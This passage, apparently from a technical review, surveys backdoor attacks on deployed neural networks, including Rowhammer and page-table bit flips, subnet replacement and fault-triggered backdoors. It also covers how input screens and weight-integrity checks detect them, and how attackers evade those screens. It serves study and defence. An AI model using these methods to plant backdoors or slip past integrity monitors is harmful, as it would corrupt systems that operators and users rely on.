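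Leaving the grey box in place reduces accuracy by as much as ten points, so a second neural network paints over it. Doan and colleagues trained this network on pictures with random holes, alongside two other networks trained to distinguish the repaired pictures from real ones. The training requires no labels, but it does require many pictures.

On four tasks, Februus reduced the attack success rate from 100% to at most 0.25%, adding between 6 and 30 milliseconds per picture. Cleaning lowered accuracy on trigger-free German road signs from 96.8% to 95.1%, and on trigger-free Belgian ones from 97.0% to 95.6%, although Doan and colleagues describe it as having no loss of performance. Accuracy was higher on cleaned pictures that had contained a trigger, at 96.6% for German signs and 97.0% for Belgian ones. This is probably because the box removes part of the sign's own symbol when there is no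 trigger to remove.

Februus also reduced the success rate from 97.95% to 15.24% for a class-specific trigger that worked on 50 of 170 people in a face-recognition task. Februus has to repaint more of the picture when the trigger is larger. When the trigger covered a quarter of a road sign, the attack succeeded only 1.93% of the time, but accuracy on the cleaned pictures fell to 80.6%. Doan and colleagues compared how well Februus and Neural Cleanse tolerate large triggers, although Neural Cleanse examines models rather than inputs.

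An attacker who knows about Februus's heat map can train the model to hide the trigger from it. In Doan and colleagues' tests, strong versions of this attack reduced both accuracy and attack success rate, and the model's average confidence in its answers dropped below 20%. Weak versions had little effect on Februus.

### Testing for outliers

Javaheripi, Samragh and colleagues (2020) designed *CLEANN* to screen inputs on small embedded devices. They considered both STRIP and Februus too demanding for such devices. CLEANN learns what clean images look like and treats anything that does not fit as a possible trigger.

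It first cuts the picture into patches of 4 by 4 or 8 by 8 pixels and converts each patch into frequencies. Low frequencies represent gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies represent sharp detail. Natural pictures consist mostly of low frequencies, whereas some artificial triggers contain far more high frequencies.

CLEANN then tries to rebuild each patch from a "dictionary" $D$ of 1,000 examples taken from clean pictures. It may use only five of them, so it approximates the patch $x$ by $Dv$, where at most five entries of $v$ are not zero. This works well for patches that resemble the dictionary and badly for others. To decide whether the error $e = x - Dv$ is unusual, CLEANN uses the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the errors on clean patches:

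$$\mathrm{dist}(e) = (e-\mu)\,\Sigma^{-1}(e-\mu)^{\top}.$$

Chebyshev's inequality limits how often clean data can be far from their mean, whatever their distribution. With $d$ numbers in each error and many clean samples, the probability that a clean patch has a distance of at least $\epsilon^2$ is at most $d/\epsilon^2$. For a picture with $K^2$ patches, this gives

$$\mathrm{FPR} \le 1 - \left(1 - \frac{d}{\epsilon^2}\right)^{K^2}.$$

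A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 64 patches of 4 by 4. To guarantee a false-positive rate of at most 1%, CLEANN could flag no more than 0.016% of clean patches. With 48 numbers per patch, the threshold would be about 306,000, while the average distance of a clean patch is 48. A threshold this high might let many triggers through, and the inequality does not limit how many. Javaheripi and colleagues chose settings for their experiments that preserved accuracy on clean data.

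CLEANN masks the patches it flags before the picture enters the network. A sticky note used as a trigger may have ordinary frequencies, so CLEANN applies the same method again near the end of the network, this time to the features the network has extracted. The network then continues with the rebuilt features, which may have lost much of the trigger's effect.

| Task | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Right label recovered | Loss of clean accuracy |
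|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Square | 100% | 0% | 98.7% | 0.1 points |
| Road signs | Square | 99.4% | 0% | 94.7% | 0 points |
| Road signs | Firefox logo | 99.8% | 1.7% | 83.5% | 0.4 points |
| Faces | Square | 93.5% | 0% | 70.1% | 0.8 points |
| Faces | Watermark | 58.6% | 0% | 41.4% | 2.0 points |

Javaheripi and colleagues count an attack as stopped whenever either test flags the input, even if the model then gives a wrong label. On faces with a watermark covering much of the picture, CLEANN stopped every attack by this measure but recovered the right label less than half the time. Flagging is enough for a system that can refuse an input, but a car that has to act on the input also needs the right label.

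### Text, speech and language models

*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) extended STRIP to text and speech. For text, the screen replaces some of the words at random in each copy of the input instead of blending two texts. At a false-positive rate of 3%, it missed an average of 1.1% of triggered texts and 3.55% of triggered recordings.

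Replacing words works best against short triggers. If the screen replaces half of the words, a one-word trigger survives in half of the copies, but a five-word trigger survives intact in only about 3%. The model would treat the other copies as ordinary text, so the entropy would look normal. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often still work in language models, which would help the screen catch longer triggers.

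The text models in these tests had at most 4.1 million weights and assigned one of two labels to film reviews or one of ten to consumer complaints. The results are therefore weak evidence about language models with billions of weights that write free text. To adapt STRIP to those models, a defender would have to generate several extra replies for every request and find a way to measure whether the replies to different copies of the request are suspiciously alike.

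### When a defender can recognise a triggered input

STRIP, Februus and CLEANN each depend on an assumption about triggers. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied what a defender can achieve without one. They describe the problem as a game with functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a function $f$ from a known class $\mathcal{F}$ and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs.
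2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function $f^*$ from the same class that gives a different answer on the trigger but on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs:
$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[f^*(x)\ne f(x)] \le \varepsilon, \qquad f^*(x^*) \ne f(x^*).$$
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either $f$ and a random input or $f^*$ and the trigger, and has to decide which.

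The defender sees the complete description of the function it receives, including the weights if the function is a neural network, and can test the function on further inputs from $\mathcal{D}$. The defender does not see the other function, and would win half the time by guessing.

The defender has a chance because the trigger is random and the attacker doesn't know it in advance. Suppose every function in the class answers 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an original that answers 1 on the trigger and an altered version that answers 1 on some other random input. Whether the function was the original or the altered version, the defender would see a function that answers 1 in a random place, along with an unrelated input, and could only guess which version it was.

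With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed probability of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ stands for a constant factor. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of answers.

The defender can screen a suspicious input by predicting its answer from other examples. Suppose the VC dimension is 10 and the backdoor affects at most one input in 100,000. The defender draws about 20,000 examples, which have at most a 20% chance of including an altered answer, and uses them to predict the suspicious input's answer. After repeating this many times with new examples, the defender rejects the input if most predictions differ from the function's actual answer. The error rate is at most about 0.15%.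 If the backdoor could affect one input in 1,000, each round could safely use only about 200 examples, and the limit on the error rate would rise to 15%. A rarer backdoor is easier to recognise because it is a more unusual exception to an otherwise simple rule.

Prediction can take too long to be practical. Christiano and colleagues prove that if a defender can learn a class of functions efficiently, an efficient defence exists for that class. But for general computer circuits, an attacker can scramble the function so that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, even when given the trigger. This second result relies on cryptographic assumptions, as do Goldwasser and colleagues' results on inspecting whole models.

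Sometimes a defender can recognise the trigger without learning the function. In a decision tree, for example, each input follows a series of yes-or-no questions to a final branch. If all inputs are equally likely, only about one in a million reaches a given branch that is 20 questions long, so a backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long branch. The defender can reject every input that reaches a branch of 20 or more questions. In a tree with 1,000 final branches, this would wrongly reject at most about 0.1% of ordinary inputs.

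The theorems do not guarantee that STRIP or any similar screen will work, because real attackers choose their own triggers. The VC dimension of a neural network also grows with the number of weights, so for a large network the theorems' limit is useful only for extremely rare backdoors.

### When an attacker alters a clean model

Screening inputs is the same task whether a model arrived trojaned or an attacker planted the backdoor later by changing a clean model's weights in memory. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao and colleagues, 2020) tested STRIP in the second case, on a small classifier for handwritten digits. The researchers changed up to 1,000 weights in each layer after training, as an intruder with administrator rights could do in memory.

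An attack that ignored STRIP succeeded on 99.97% of triggered digits, but their entropies were close to zero, so a simple threshold could have filtered them out. When the attackers chose their changes to the model to evade STRIP, the attack still succeeded 95.16% of the time, and the entropies of triggered and clean digits became almost identical. Both also matched those of the original model, so setting the threshold while the model was still clean would not have helped. However, accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.24% to 97.36%, which regular testing might reveal.

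Costales and colleagues argue that an attacker could fool Februus as easily as STRIP, but they tested only STRIP. Doan and colleagues' experiments with hidden triggers suggest that Februus is harder to evade. STRIP could plausibly also catch backdoors planted by bit flips, such as that of Rakin and colleagues, because their trigger works on many different pictures, though this is inferred from how the attack works rather than measured.

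*Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) describes a newer attack triggered by a physical fault in the hardware, which may leave nothing in the input to find. The paper still uses STRIP, then seven years old, to represent input filters in its tests. In principle, STRIP could react to such a trigger only if the fault also affected the blended copies.

A screen helps only while its own code and data are intact. An intruder with administrator rights could set STRIP's threshold to zero or skip the check. The operator should therefore keep the threshold and the clean pictures where the attacker cannot change them, and should not recalculate the threshold from a model that may have been altered. STRIP could run on a separate machine because it needs only the model's outputs. This would be harder for Februus and CLEANN, which use values from inside the network.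 Detection at run time is sufficient if the attacker has only one opportunity to change the model, as Christiano and colleagues note, but an intruder who remains in the system can change it repeatedly.

In Christiano and colleagues' game, a defender who also had the original function would always win by running the input through it and comparing the answers. The operator of a clean model could do the same with a protected copy, but if that copy can process every request, the operator might as well use it to serve users directly. Comparing the weights at intervals takes much less computation, and a screen can help between checks. In the earlier example of a service that checks its weights every ten minutes, an attacker could send up to 33,000 triggered requests before the operator restored the model. A screen that misses 1.85% of them would let about 610 through. Against an attacker who has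 matched the entropies as Costales and colleagues did, a screen with a 1% false-positive rate would stop only about 330.

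## How a deployed clean model can be altered

To plant a backdoor in a clean model that is already running, an attacker needs a set of weight changes that create the backdoor without spoiling the model's ordinary answers, and a way to make those changes on somebody else's computer. The first attacks dealt only with finding the weight changes and assumed that the attacker could flip any bit in memory. When researchers later tried such attacks on real memory chips, some worked much less well than they had under that assumption.

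### Targeted Bit Trojan

In Rakin and colleagues' Targeted Bit Trojan, the attacker does almost all the work in advance, on a separate copy of the model. The attacker focuses on the last layer, where an image classifier computes each label's score as a weighted sum of the outputs of the neurons before it. Using a small batch of test pictures, the attacker picks the neurons that most influence the score of the target label $t$. The attacker then creates a trigger by adjusting the pixels of a small square until all of these neurons respond strongly to it.

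The next step is to connect this response to the target label. The attacker retrains only the weights between the chosen neurons and the label's score, to minimise

$$\ell\big(f(x),\, y\big) + \ell\big(f(B(x)),\, t\big).$$

The first term is small when the network classifies clean pictures correctly, and the second is small when it assigns label $t$ to triggered ones. The attacker flips the bits in the running copy that differ between the old and new weights.

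Rakin and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-18, a common image classifier, with 8-bit weights and a clean accuracy of 91.9% on CIFAR-10. The trigger covered about a tenth of the picture.

| Weights changed | Bits flipped | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 79.7% | 79.5% |
| 24 | 84 | 91.9% | 82.3% |
| 97 | 413 | 93.2% | 89.1% |
| 188 | 803 | 95.6% | 89.2% |

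The paper's abstract highlights the result with 84 bit flips, out of the model's 88 million bits, but omits the drop of almost ten points in clean accuracy. An operator who regularly tested the running service would notice such a loss. With 413 flips, the loss was under three points and much easier to miss.

The results also varied with the target label and the task. With about 150 changed weights, the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time for one label and 80.8% for another. Moving the trigger to a different corner raised the lower figure to 96.4%. On photographs of house numbers, with a different network, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 73.9%, and the attack succeeded 73.8% of the time.

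Rakin and colleagues calculated which bits to flip and measured the effect on the altered network, but they did not report flipping bits in real memory.

### Fewer changes to memory

Later attacks needed fewer changes. ProFlip searches for the most effective bits instead of retraining a fixed group of weights. *Deep-TROJ*, by Ahmed, Zhou and colleagues, reports that ProFlip needed 12 bit flips on ResNet-18, with an attack success rate of 97.9% and a clean accuracy of 90.3%.

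The Deep-TROJ attack leaves the stored weights unchanged and alters where the computer looks for them. The computer uses a page table to translate the virtual addresses in a program into physical locations in memory. If an attacker flips the right bits in this table, the model reads one block of its weights where it should read another. The attacker can't choose arbitrary new values, so Deep-TROJ searches the model for existing blocks that will create the backdoor when they replace others.

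With five changed addresses, Deep-TROJ had an attack success rate of 99.6% and a clean accuracy of 92.5% on ResNet-18. Ahmed and colleagues compare these five changes with ProFlip's 12 bit flips, but the two counts aren't equivalent because changing one address may take several flips. Each change also replaces a block of 128 weights, so five changes can alter up to 640 weights.

The block size may also be unrealistic. Operating systems usually manage memory in 4,096-byte pages, which can each hold 4,096 weights of 8 bits, so redirecting one page would probably replace far more of the model than Ahmed and colleagues assumed. They relied on earlier research to argue that an attacker can cause such faults, and reported no hardware test. Their attacker also used the whole CIFAR-10 training set, whereas Rakin and colleagues' attacker had only 128 test pictures.

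Deep-TROJ leaves the original weights intact in memory, so a defender's checking program would find the change only if it looked up the weights through the same page table as the model.

OneFlip, the attack presented in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), reduced the number of bit flips needed to one. It targets models with full-precision weights, where flipping an exponent bit can change a weight by orders of magnitude. Across four image datasets, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on average and reduced clean accuracy by only 0.06%.

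### Less knowledge of the model

These attacks require the attacker to know the model's weights. Qi, Xie and colleagues showed in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* that knowing only the network's structure can be enough, so keeping the weights secret may not prevent an attack. Their attacker trains a very narrow network that outputs about 0 on ordinary pictures and a large number, such as 20, on pictures containing the trigger. The attacker then writes this network over an equally narrow strip of the victim's model, cuts the strip's links to the rest of the model and connects its output to the target label's score.

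Suppose the model gives a picture of a car a score of 8 for "car" and 2 for "bird", and the attacker's target is "bird". Without the trigger, the replacement strip of weights adds nothing and the model answers "car". With the trigger, the strip raises the score for "bird" by 20 to 22, so the model answers "bird". The other weights hardly matter, so the same strip works in any model with the same structure.

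The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on every network tested. The drop in clean accuracy depended on how much spare capacity the network had. On CIFAR-10, the median drop was 0.24 percentage points for VGG-16, a large classifier, and 9.37 points for MobileNet-V2, a compact one. The trigger also worked as a physical object. A network trained on ImageNet classified photographs of a notebook, a T-shirt and a microwave as a cockerel when the trigger was in view.

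This attack changes more weights than Rowhammer can. Qi and colleagues mostly simulated it by editing weights in software, but they also showed on laboratory computers that malicious software could swap in the replacement strip of weights while the model was loading, without changing the file on disk. They warn that a computer virus could carry the strip from one machine to another, because it is the same for every copy of a network.

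*Tossing in the Dark*, by Wang, Tang and colleagues, considers a company that builds its service from a public "encoder", a large network that extracts features from pictures, and a small private "decoder" that turns those features into labels. The attacker knows the encoder's weights but can learn about the decoder only by submitting pictures to the service and reading the labels it returns.

The Groan attack uses these answers to train a substitute for the decoder, which took 3,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and 15,000 on ImageNet. The attacker then searches for a trigger and a set of flips in the encoder that work on the substitute, and hopes they will also work on the real service. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded at least 89% of the time when the attacker chose pictures that revealed more about the decoder, but at most 67% of the time with randomly chosen pictures.

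Groan needed between 11 and 136 bit flips across six networks. On average, it succeeded 89.9% of the time and reduced clean accuracy by 3.1 points. The largest network, with 632 million weights, needed the most flips. The search considered only bits that Rowhammer could flip on the team's own memory module, a common type called DDR4. Keeping part of a model secret therefore adds work for an attacker but does not prevent the attack.

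### The flips that real chips produce

Rowhammer can flip only a chip's weak cells, and each of these tends to flip in only one direction. Hammering a page of memory flips every weak cell that responds, including those the attacker doesn't want to flip.

This makes Targeted Bit Trojan impractical with Rowhammer. Its flips all fall on the weights for one label. ResNet-18 has 512 weights for each label, which usually fit in a single page if the computer stores them together. For the 84-flip version, the attacker would need a page with weak cells in exactly the 84 places the attack needs to flip and no harmful ones elsewhere. In the 8-bit tests by Roy and colleagues, ROBBIN's hammered pages averaged between 4 and 20 flips each, in places determined by the chip.

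ROBBIN therefore starts from the flips that the chip can produce. The attacker first maps the weak cells on the target machine. For each page of weights, the attacker estimates which pages of memory would help the backdoor most if all their weak cells flipped, so the estimate includes unintended flips. The attacker then tries the 20 best candidates on a copy of the model and keeps the best one that leaves clean accuracy above a set limit. If no candidate helps, the attacker puts the weights in a page without weak cells.

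Roy and colleagues ran the attack on three DDR4 modules from different manufacturers, which had weak cells in 7.1%, 36.7% and 60.9% of their pages, respectively. They also ran OneFlip and Don't Knock, an earlier attack that plans for one flip per page, with the same kind of trigger.

| Model and clean accuracy before the attack | Attack | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
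| ResNet-20, 8-bit, 90.7% | Don't Knock | 83–87% | 80.4% on average |
| ResNet-20, 8-bit, 90.7% | ROBBIN | About 90% | 85.4% on average |
| VGG-16, 8-bit, 93.6% | Don't Knock | 63% | 91.8% on average |
| VGG-16, 8-bit, 93.6% | ROBBIN | Above 90% | 91.4% on average |
| ResNet-20, 32-bit, 90.2% | OneFlip, on the two weaker modules | 83.2% and 66.7% | 77.7% and 64.2% |
| ResNet-20, 32-bit, 90.2% | ROBBIN | About 90% | About 85% |
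| VGG-16, 32-bit, 93.3% | OneFlip | 70–86% | 53–75% |
| VGG-16, 32-bit, 93.3% | ROBBIN | Above 90% | Above 85% |

OneFlip worked well with ResNet-20 on the module with the fewest weak cells. On the other modules, and with the larger VGG-16, unintended flips changed some weights by orders of magnitude and ruined the model's accuracy. Roy and colleagues used their own hammering settings for all three attacks, which may have caused more of these flips than OneFlip's designers would have accepted. Even so, an attacker cannot expect every machine to match the average accuracy loss of 0.06% that Li and colleagues report.

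Compared with OneFlip in theory, ROBBIN is more reliable but easier to notice. It reduced ResNet-20's clean accuracy by about five percentage points. A regular test with 1,000 labelled pictures would usually reveal a drop of that size if it were run on the copy of the model in use.

ROBBIN's success rate also overstates the effect of the flips. The attacker designs the trigger pixel by pixel for the network, so it can produce the attacker's label before any bit has flipped. In clean copies of ResNet-20, the trigger alone did so 62% of the time with 8-bit weights and 49% with 32-bit weights. On one module, the flips raised these rates to 95% and 90%. Restoring the original weights would remove the backdoor, but the trigger would still work about half the time.

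Targeted Bit Trojan, Groan and Deep-TROJ also optimise their triggers for the network. Rakin and colleagues do not report how often their trigger works on a clean model, so it is unclear how much of their 92% success rate comes from the bit flips.

### Models that run on graphics processors

In many laptops and small devices, the graphics processor and main processor share a chip and memory. In *BridgeHammer*, Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) showed that a program on the main processor can plant a backdoor in a model running on the graphics processor. They used ROBBIN's method to choose which bits to flip. The new difficulty was timing, because the attacker has to move the weights into weak pages and flip the bits at particular moments while the service starts up.

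The tests covered three image classifiers, each with 8-bit and 32-bit weights, on one desktop computer with a 2017 Intel processor. The attack succeeded 88.9% of the time on average, and average clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 86.3%. The largest drop in clean accuracy was 11 points, for a 32-bit ResNet-50. The attacks hammered 18 to 342 memory pages and flipped 70 to 1,701 bits.

The attacker in these tests could also pause the victim's program twice during start-up. On Linux, which the test machine ran, an ordinary program can normally pause only programs belonging to the same user. An intruder with that much access might have simpler ways to tamper with the model, so the results are better evidence about the hardware than about how likely the attack is.

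Larger services usually run on separate graphics cards. A program on the main processor can't hammer a card's own memory, but GPUHammer and GPUThor showed that a program running on the card can. Neither attack planted a backdoor in a model.

Inserting a targeted backdoor is harder than causing general damage because the attacker has to control which part of memory holds which weights, and the software for graphics processors hides these locations. This hinders attackers but does not guarantee protection. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* lists an attack on medical-imaging models running on graphics cards among recent Rowhammer research.

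### What the attacks require

The evidence for these attacks ranges from calculations on a copy of a model to complete attacks on a working computer:

| Attack | What the attacker knows | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted Bit Trojan and ProFlip | All the weights | Simulation |
| Deep-TROJ | All the weights and training data | Simulation, with assumed page-table faults |
| Subnet replacement (Qi and colleagues) | The network's structure | Simulation, and malicious software on laboratory computers |
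| Groan | The public encoder and the service's answers | Rowhammer on one type of DDR4 module |
| OneFlip | All the weights | Rowhammer on three DDR4 modules, by Roy and colleagues |
| ROBBIN | All the weights | Rowhammer on three DDR4 modules |
| BridgeHammer | All the weights | Rowhammer on one Intel computer with shared memory |

A Rowhammer attacker needs a program running on the same physical machine as the model, vulnerable memory, and time to map the memory's weak cells before the attack. The attacker must also be able to influence where the operating system puts the weights. In Groan and BridgeHammer, this requires permission to read the victim's weight file.

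Roy and colleagues assume that the service stays on the same machine for a long time, so that the attacker can keep using the same map. But the map may become outdated sooner. Wang and colleagues, who developed Groan, point out that many computers scramble data before storing it and change the scrambling at every restart. A cell that turned a 1 into a 0 before the restart may then turn a 0 into a 1. The attacker would also have to make a new map if the service moved to another machine.

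These limits do not apply to an intruder with administrator rights, who can write any values into memory. Such an intruder could make many changes and choose ones that barely reduce clean accuracy. A defence that works only against a few bit flips, or only against flips in certain places, therefore protects against Rowhammer but not against this stronger attacker.

Researchers carried out all the attacks in the table in simulation or on their own machines. Their work shows that somebody could alter a deployed model in this way, but not whether or how often criminals do so. A lack of reported cases would be only weak evidence of safety, because the altered bits disappear when the service reloads the model. Qi and colleagues also observe that people who deploy neural networks seldom check even the weight file.

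### A backdoor triggered by a physical fault

A hardware fault can also activate an existing backdoor. In LATCH, the attack described in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, the attacker plants the backdoor before deployment by poisoning the training data or editing the weights after training. The trigger is a wrong value inside the network, which the attacker produces by disturbing the chip at the right moment during a calculation, for example with an electromagnetic pulse from a nearby probe.

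The team used small image classifiers on a type of microcontroller common in embedded devices. They first studied a chip of the same type to learn which wrong values a pulse could reliably cause. For example, one pulse changed a single byte in an intermediate result to 127. They then set that byte to 127 in 10% of the training examples and changed the labels of those examples to "7", so that the network learned to answer "7" whenever the byte had that value.

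Without an electromagnetic pulse, the networks were about as accurate as clean ones. Between 5.8% and 34.3% of pulses had the intended effect, depending on the network and the part of the calculation under attack, and every pulse that did made the network output the attacker's label. In a test where 13% of pulses worked, the attacker needed a median of six attempts. That success rate would be enough against a device the attacker can stay near for a while, but not against one that makes a single important decision.

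Detectors that look for a trigger in the input do badly against this attack. Of four detectors tested on CIFAR-10, including Neural Cleanse and STRIP, three caught a backdoor with its trigger in the picture, but none caught one with its trigger after the second layer. The team also adapted STRIP to cause the same fault while testing each input. This version caught nearly every triggered input but also rejected nearly every clean one.

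A pulse of this kind did not noticeably affect the accuracy of a network without the backdoor. The weights do not change after deployment, so a weight-integrity check would pass before, during and after the attack. Although the fault occurs at run time, the defender received a trojaned model, so the attack belongs to the unknown-model game.

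## Protecting the weights of a clean model

The operator of a clean model can check for tampering by comparing the weights with a reference copy, without knowing what a backdoor looks like. This comparison would be a complete defence against changes to the weights if the operator could run it continuously and nobody could interfere with it. Real defences check only at intervals or check only part of the model, and each relies on some part of the computer that the attacker cannot reach.

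### What the defender has to trust

An attacker who can replace a stored hash with one that matches the altered weights will pass every check. This is difficult with Rowhammer because hashes are small. *HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) reports that its method stores less than 5 KB of secrets. *BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey of 40 memory modules in which the worst had about 65 weak bits per million. On that module, 5 KB would contain two or three weak bits on average. Flipping one of them would usually just cause a false alarm. To hide a change, the attacker needs a weak bit at every position where the old and new hashes differ. An intruder with administrator rights can write the new hash directly, so the operator should keep the hashes on another machine or in memory that even an administrator cannot change.

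The checking program needs the same protection as the hashes, since an attacker who disables it doesn't have to alter them. It also has to read the same memory as the model, or it would miss an attack such as Deep-TROJ.

Finally, the operator has to compute the reference hash from unmodified weights. Qi and colleagues' malicious software altered a model while it was loading, so a reference hash computed from memory afterwards would have matched the backdoored weights. Computing the reference in advance from a trusted file, then comparing it with a hash of the weights in memory as soon as loading ends, is safer. Many programs convert weights to another number format as they load them, so the operator may first have to do the same conversion on a trusted machine.

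### Checking weights as the model reads them

RADAR checks the weights during the model's own calculations. Whenever the processor fetches weights from main memory, RADAR tests them before the network uses them, so the attacker has almost no time between the check and the use. The method has five steps:

1. Divide the weights of each layer into groups of $G$, choosing the members of each group from places far apart in the layer.
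2. Use a secret 16-bit key to decide which weights in a group change sign, and add up the results to get a sum $M$.
3. Reduce the sum to a signature of two bits and store it in secure memory on the chip:

$$S_A = \lfloor M/256 \rfloor \bmod 2, \qquad S_B = \lfloor M/128 \rfloor \bmod 2.$$

4. While the model is running, compute each group's signature again and compare it with the stored one.
5. If the signatures differ, set every weight in the group to zero.

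The designers chose this signature to stop the progressive bit-flip attack, which ruins a model's accuracy by repeatedly flipping whichever bit increases the loss most. *RADAR* reports that in 100 attacks of ten flips each, every flip on ResNet-20 and 91% of flips on ResNet-18 hit the highest bit of an 8-bit weight. Flipping that bit changes the sum by 128, which always changes $S_B$.

The weights in the earlier checksum example are 5, −3, 7 and 2. If the key leaves all their signs unchanged, they sum to 11 and both signature bits are 0. Flipping the highest bit of the 5 lowers the sum to −117, and both signature bits become 1. If the attacker also flips the highest bit of the −3, that weight becomes 125, the sum returns to 11 and the check passes.

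The secret key makes such pairs harder to find. If the key reverses the sign of the −3, the sum is 17 before the two flips and −239 after them, and $S_A$ changes from 0 to 1. An attacker who doesn't know the key has to guess which weights share a group, and a pair of flips in the same group has a 50% chance of cancelling out.

With groups of 512 weights, RADAR detected about 96% of bit flips on ResNet-18. Its signatures took up 5.6 KB, and checking them added 1.8% to the running time on a simulated processor. A cyclic redundancy check, a standard error-detecting code, would have needed 36.4 KB and added about 10%.

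The signature is much less sensitive to flips in lower bits. Flipping the second-highest bit changes the sum by 64, which alters the signature only about half the time. The attack on ResNet-20 needed about 30 such flips, compared with ten of the highest bit, and RADAR's designers suggest adding a third signature bit to catch these flips. The backdoor attack Targeted Bit Trojan flips about four bits in each weight it changes, so many of its flips fall on lower bits. The designers tested RADAR only against the attack that lowers accuracy.

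RADAR assumes that the attacker cannot reach the secure memory or alter the operating system. It therefore defends against Rowhammer, but an intruder with administrator rights could switch it off.

### Checking only the likely targets

HASHTAG saves time by checking only a few layers. It computes a one-byte hash of each chosen layer, starting from a table $T$ that contains the numbers 0 to 255 in random order. It reads the layer's weights $x_1, x_2, \dots$ in a secret order and updates the hash after each one:

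$$h_n = T[h_{n-1} \oplus x_n].$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for XOR, which compares two bytes bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Because every entry in the table is different, changing a single weight always changes the final hash. If the attacker changes two or more weights in a layer, a later change can cancel an earlier one, leaving the hash the same with a probability of 1 in 256. An alteration that passes the check once will keep passing until the operator chooses a new table or order.

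Javaheripi and Koushanfar choose the layers by estimating how much the loss would change if a weight $p$ had the opposite sign. Their estimate is proportional to

$$\left(p\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p}\right)^2,$$

and a layer's score is the average for its five most sensitive weights. They ran the progressive bit-flip attack 50 times on each of six image classifiers. Checking between one and five layers was enough to detect every attack, without any false alarms. It needed at most 1.3 KB and added less than 1% to the time the models took on a small graphics processor. An earlier method, WED, encodes the most sensitive weights and uses a trained classifier to recognise changes in them. It detected 96% of attacks on ResNet-20 but needed 47 KB and had a false-positive rate of 12%.

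HASHTAG's perfect detection rate depends on the attacker changing layers that HASHTAG checks. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume the attacker knows which layers are checked, but the attack they ran did not use this knowledge. On ResNet-20, layers 1 and 7 were the most sensitive, and checking two layers caught every attack on accuracy. Targeted Bit Trojan changes only the last layer, so a check of layers 1 and 7 would miss it. Javaheripi and Koushanfar argue that HASHTAG also works against attacks with other aims, but this is true only if it checks the layers those attacks change. Checking all 21 layers of ResNet-18 would take only about 5.4 KB, but HASHTAG would then have to read every weight.

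NeuroPots tries to influence where the attacker strikes. Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues (2025), in *Crossfire*, explain how it turns some neurons into bait. It multiplies the output $o$ of a chosen neuron by a factor $\gamma$ greater than 1 and divides the weight $w$ that follows by the same factor. The product is still $wo$, but if an attacker adds $\Delta w$ to the stored weight, it becomes

$$\left(\frac{w}{\gamma} + \Delta w\right)\gamma o = wo + \gamma\,\Delta w\,o.$$

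With $\gamma = 2$, a given change does twice as much damage on a bait neuron as on an ordinary one. An attacker looking for the most damaging bits should therefore choose the bait. NeuroPots stores checksums and original values for the bait weights only, so it can restore them exactly but doesn't detect changes elsewhere.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, NeuroPots stopped every attack by an attacker who knew about the defence and tried to avoid it. It added 3.9% to the running time and reduced accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. The bait was attractive because the attacker was trying to ruin accuracy. It might not attract a backdoor attacker, who looks for different weights, or one who plans around a chip's weak cells, as in ROBBIN, and so can't always choose the most damaging weights.

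Kummer and colleagues tested NeuroPots on graph neural networks, which process data such as the structure of molecules. After 15 bit flips by an attack designed for these networks, NeuroPots restored the exact original weights in only 5% of cases. In most of the other cases, the attack had changed weights outside the bait.

### Protecting the checking program

A company can compile a neural network into a single program that contains both the weights and the instructions for using them. Any checking routine is then part of the same program. Chen and colleagues flipped the instruction bits of 13 such programs one at a time. On average, 2.9% of the bits were each enough to reduce accuracy to the level of guessing, and about 80% of these made the program give most inputs the same label.

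One bit flip turned an instruction that copies a number into two instructions that end the current function. Any checksum comparison later in that function would never run. Storing the weights in a low-precision format did not noticeably protect against flips of this kind.

Chen and colleagues' defence, BitShield, protects the instructions in two ways. Before each layer of the network, the program computes a checksum of its own instructions and stops if the result is wrong. Because an attacker might skip this comparison, BitShield also makes a second check depend on the checksum. The compiler scrambles some of the numbers this check uses by combining them with the correct checksum $c_0$, and the running program unscrambles them with the checksum $c$ that it has just computed:

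$$(w \oplus c_0) \oplus c = w \quad \text{only if } c = c_0.$$

If an instruction has changed, the check works with the wrong numbers and will probably raise an alarm.

The second check looks for unusual behaviour in the network. For each input, BitShield calculates how much the last layer's weights would have to change to turn the network's answer into a uniform guess. It adds up the sizes of these changes and compares the total with the range observed on the training data, widened somewhat to avoid false alarms. BitShield therefore stores the limits of this range rather than a hash of the weights.

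In simulations with memory chips of different quality, all 5,000 attacks on the instructions failed. In 2,346 of them, the attacker could not find a suitable flip. Attacks on the weights failed 92.5% of the time, and about 85% of the time when the attacker avoided up to 90% of the weights that most affected the check. The paper's overall figure of 97.5% is the average for two kinds of instruction attack and one kind of weight attack. BitShield increased running time by 2.5% on average, and by 8.2% for an ImageNet classifier, whose 1,000 labels make the last layer larger.

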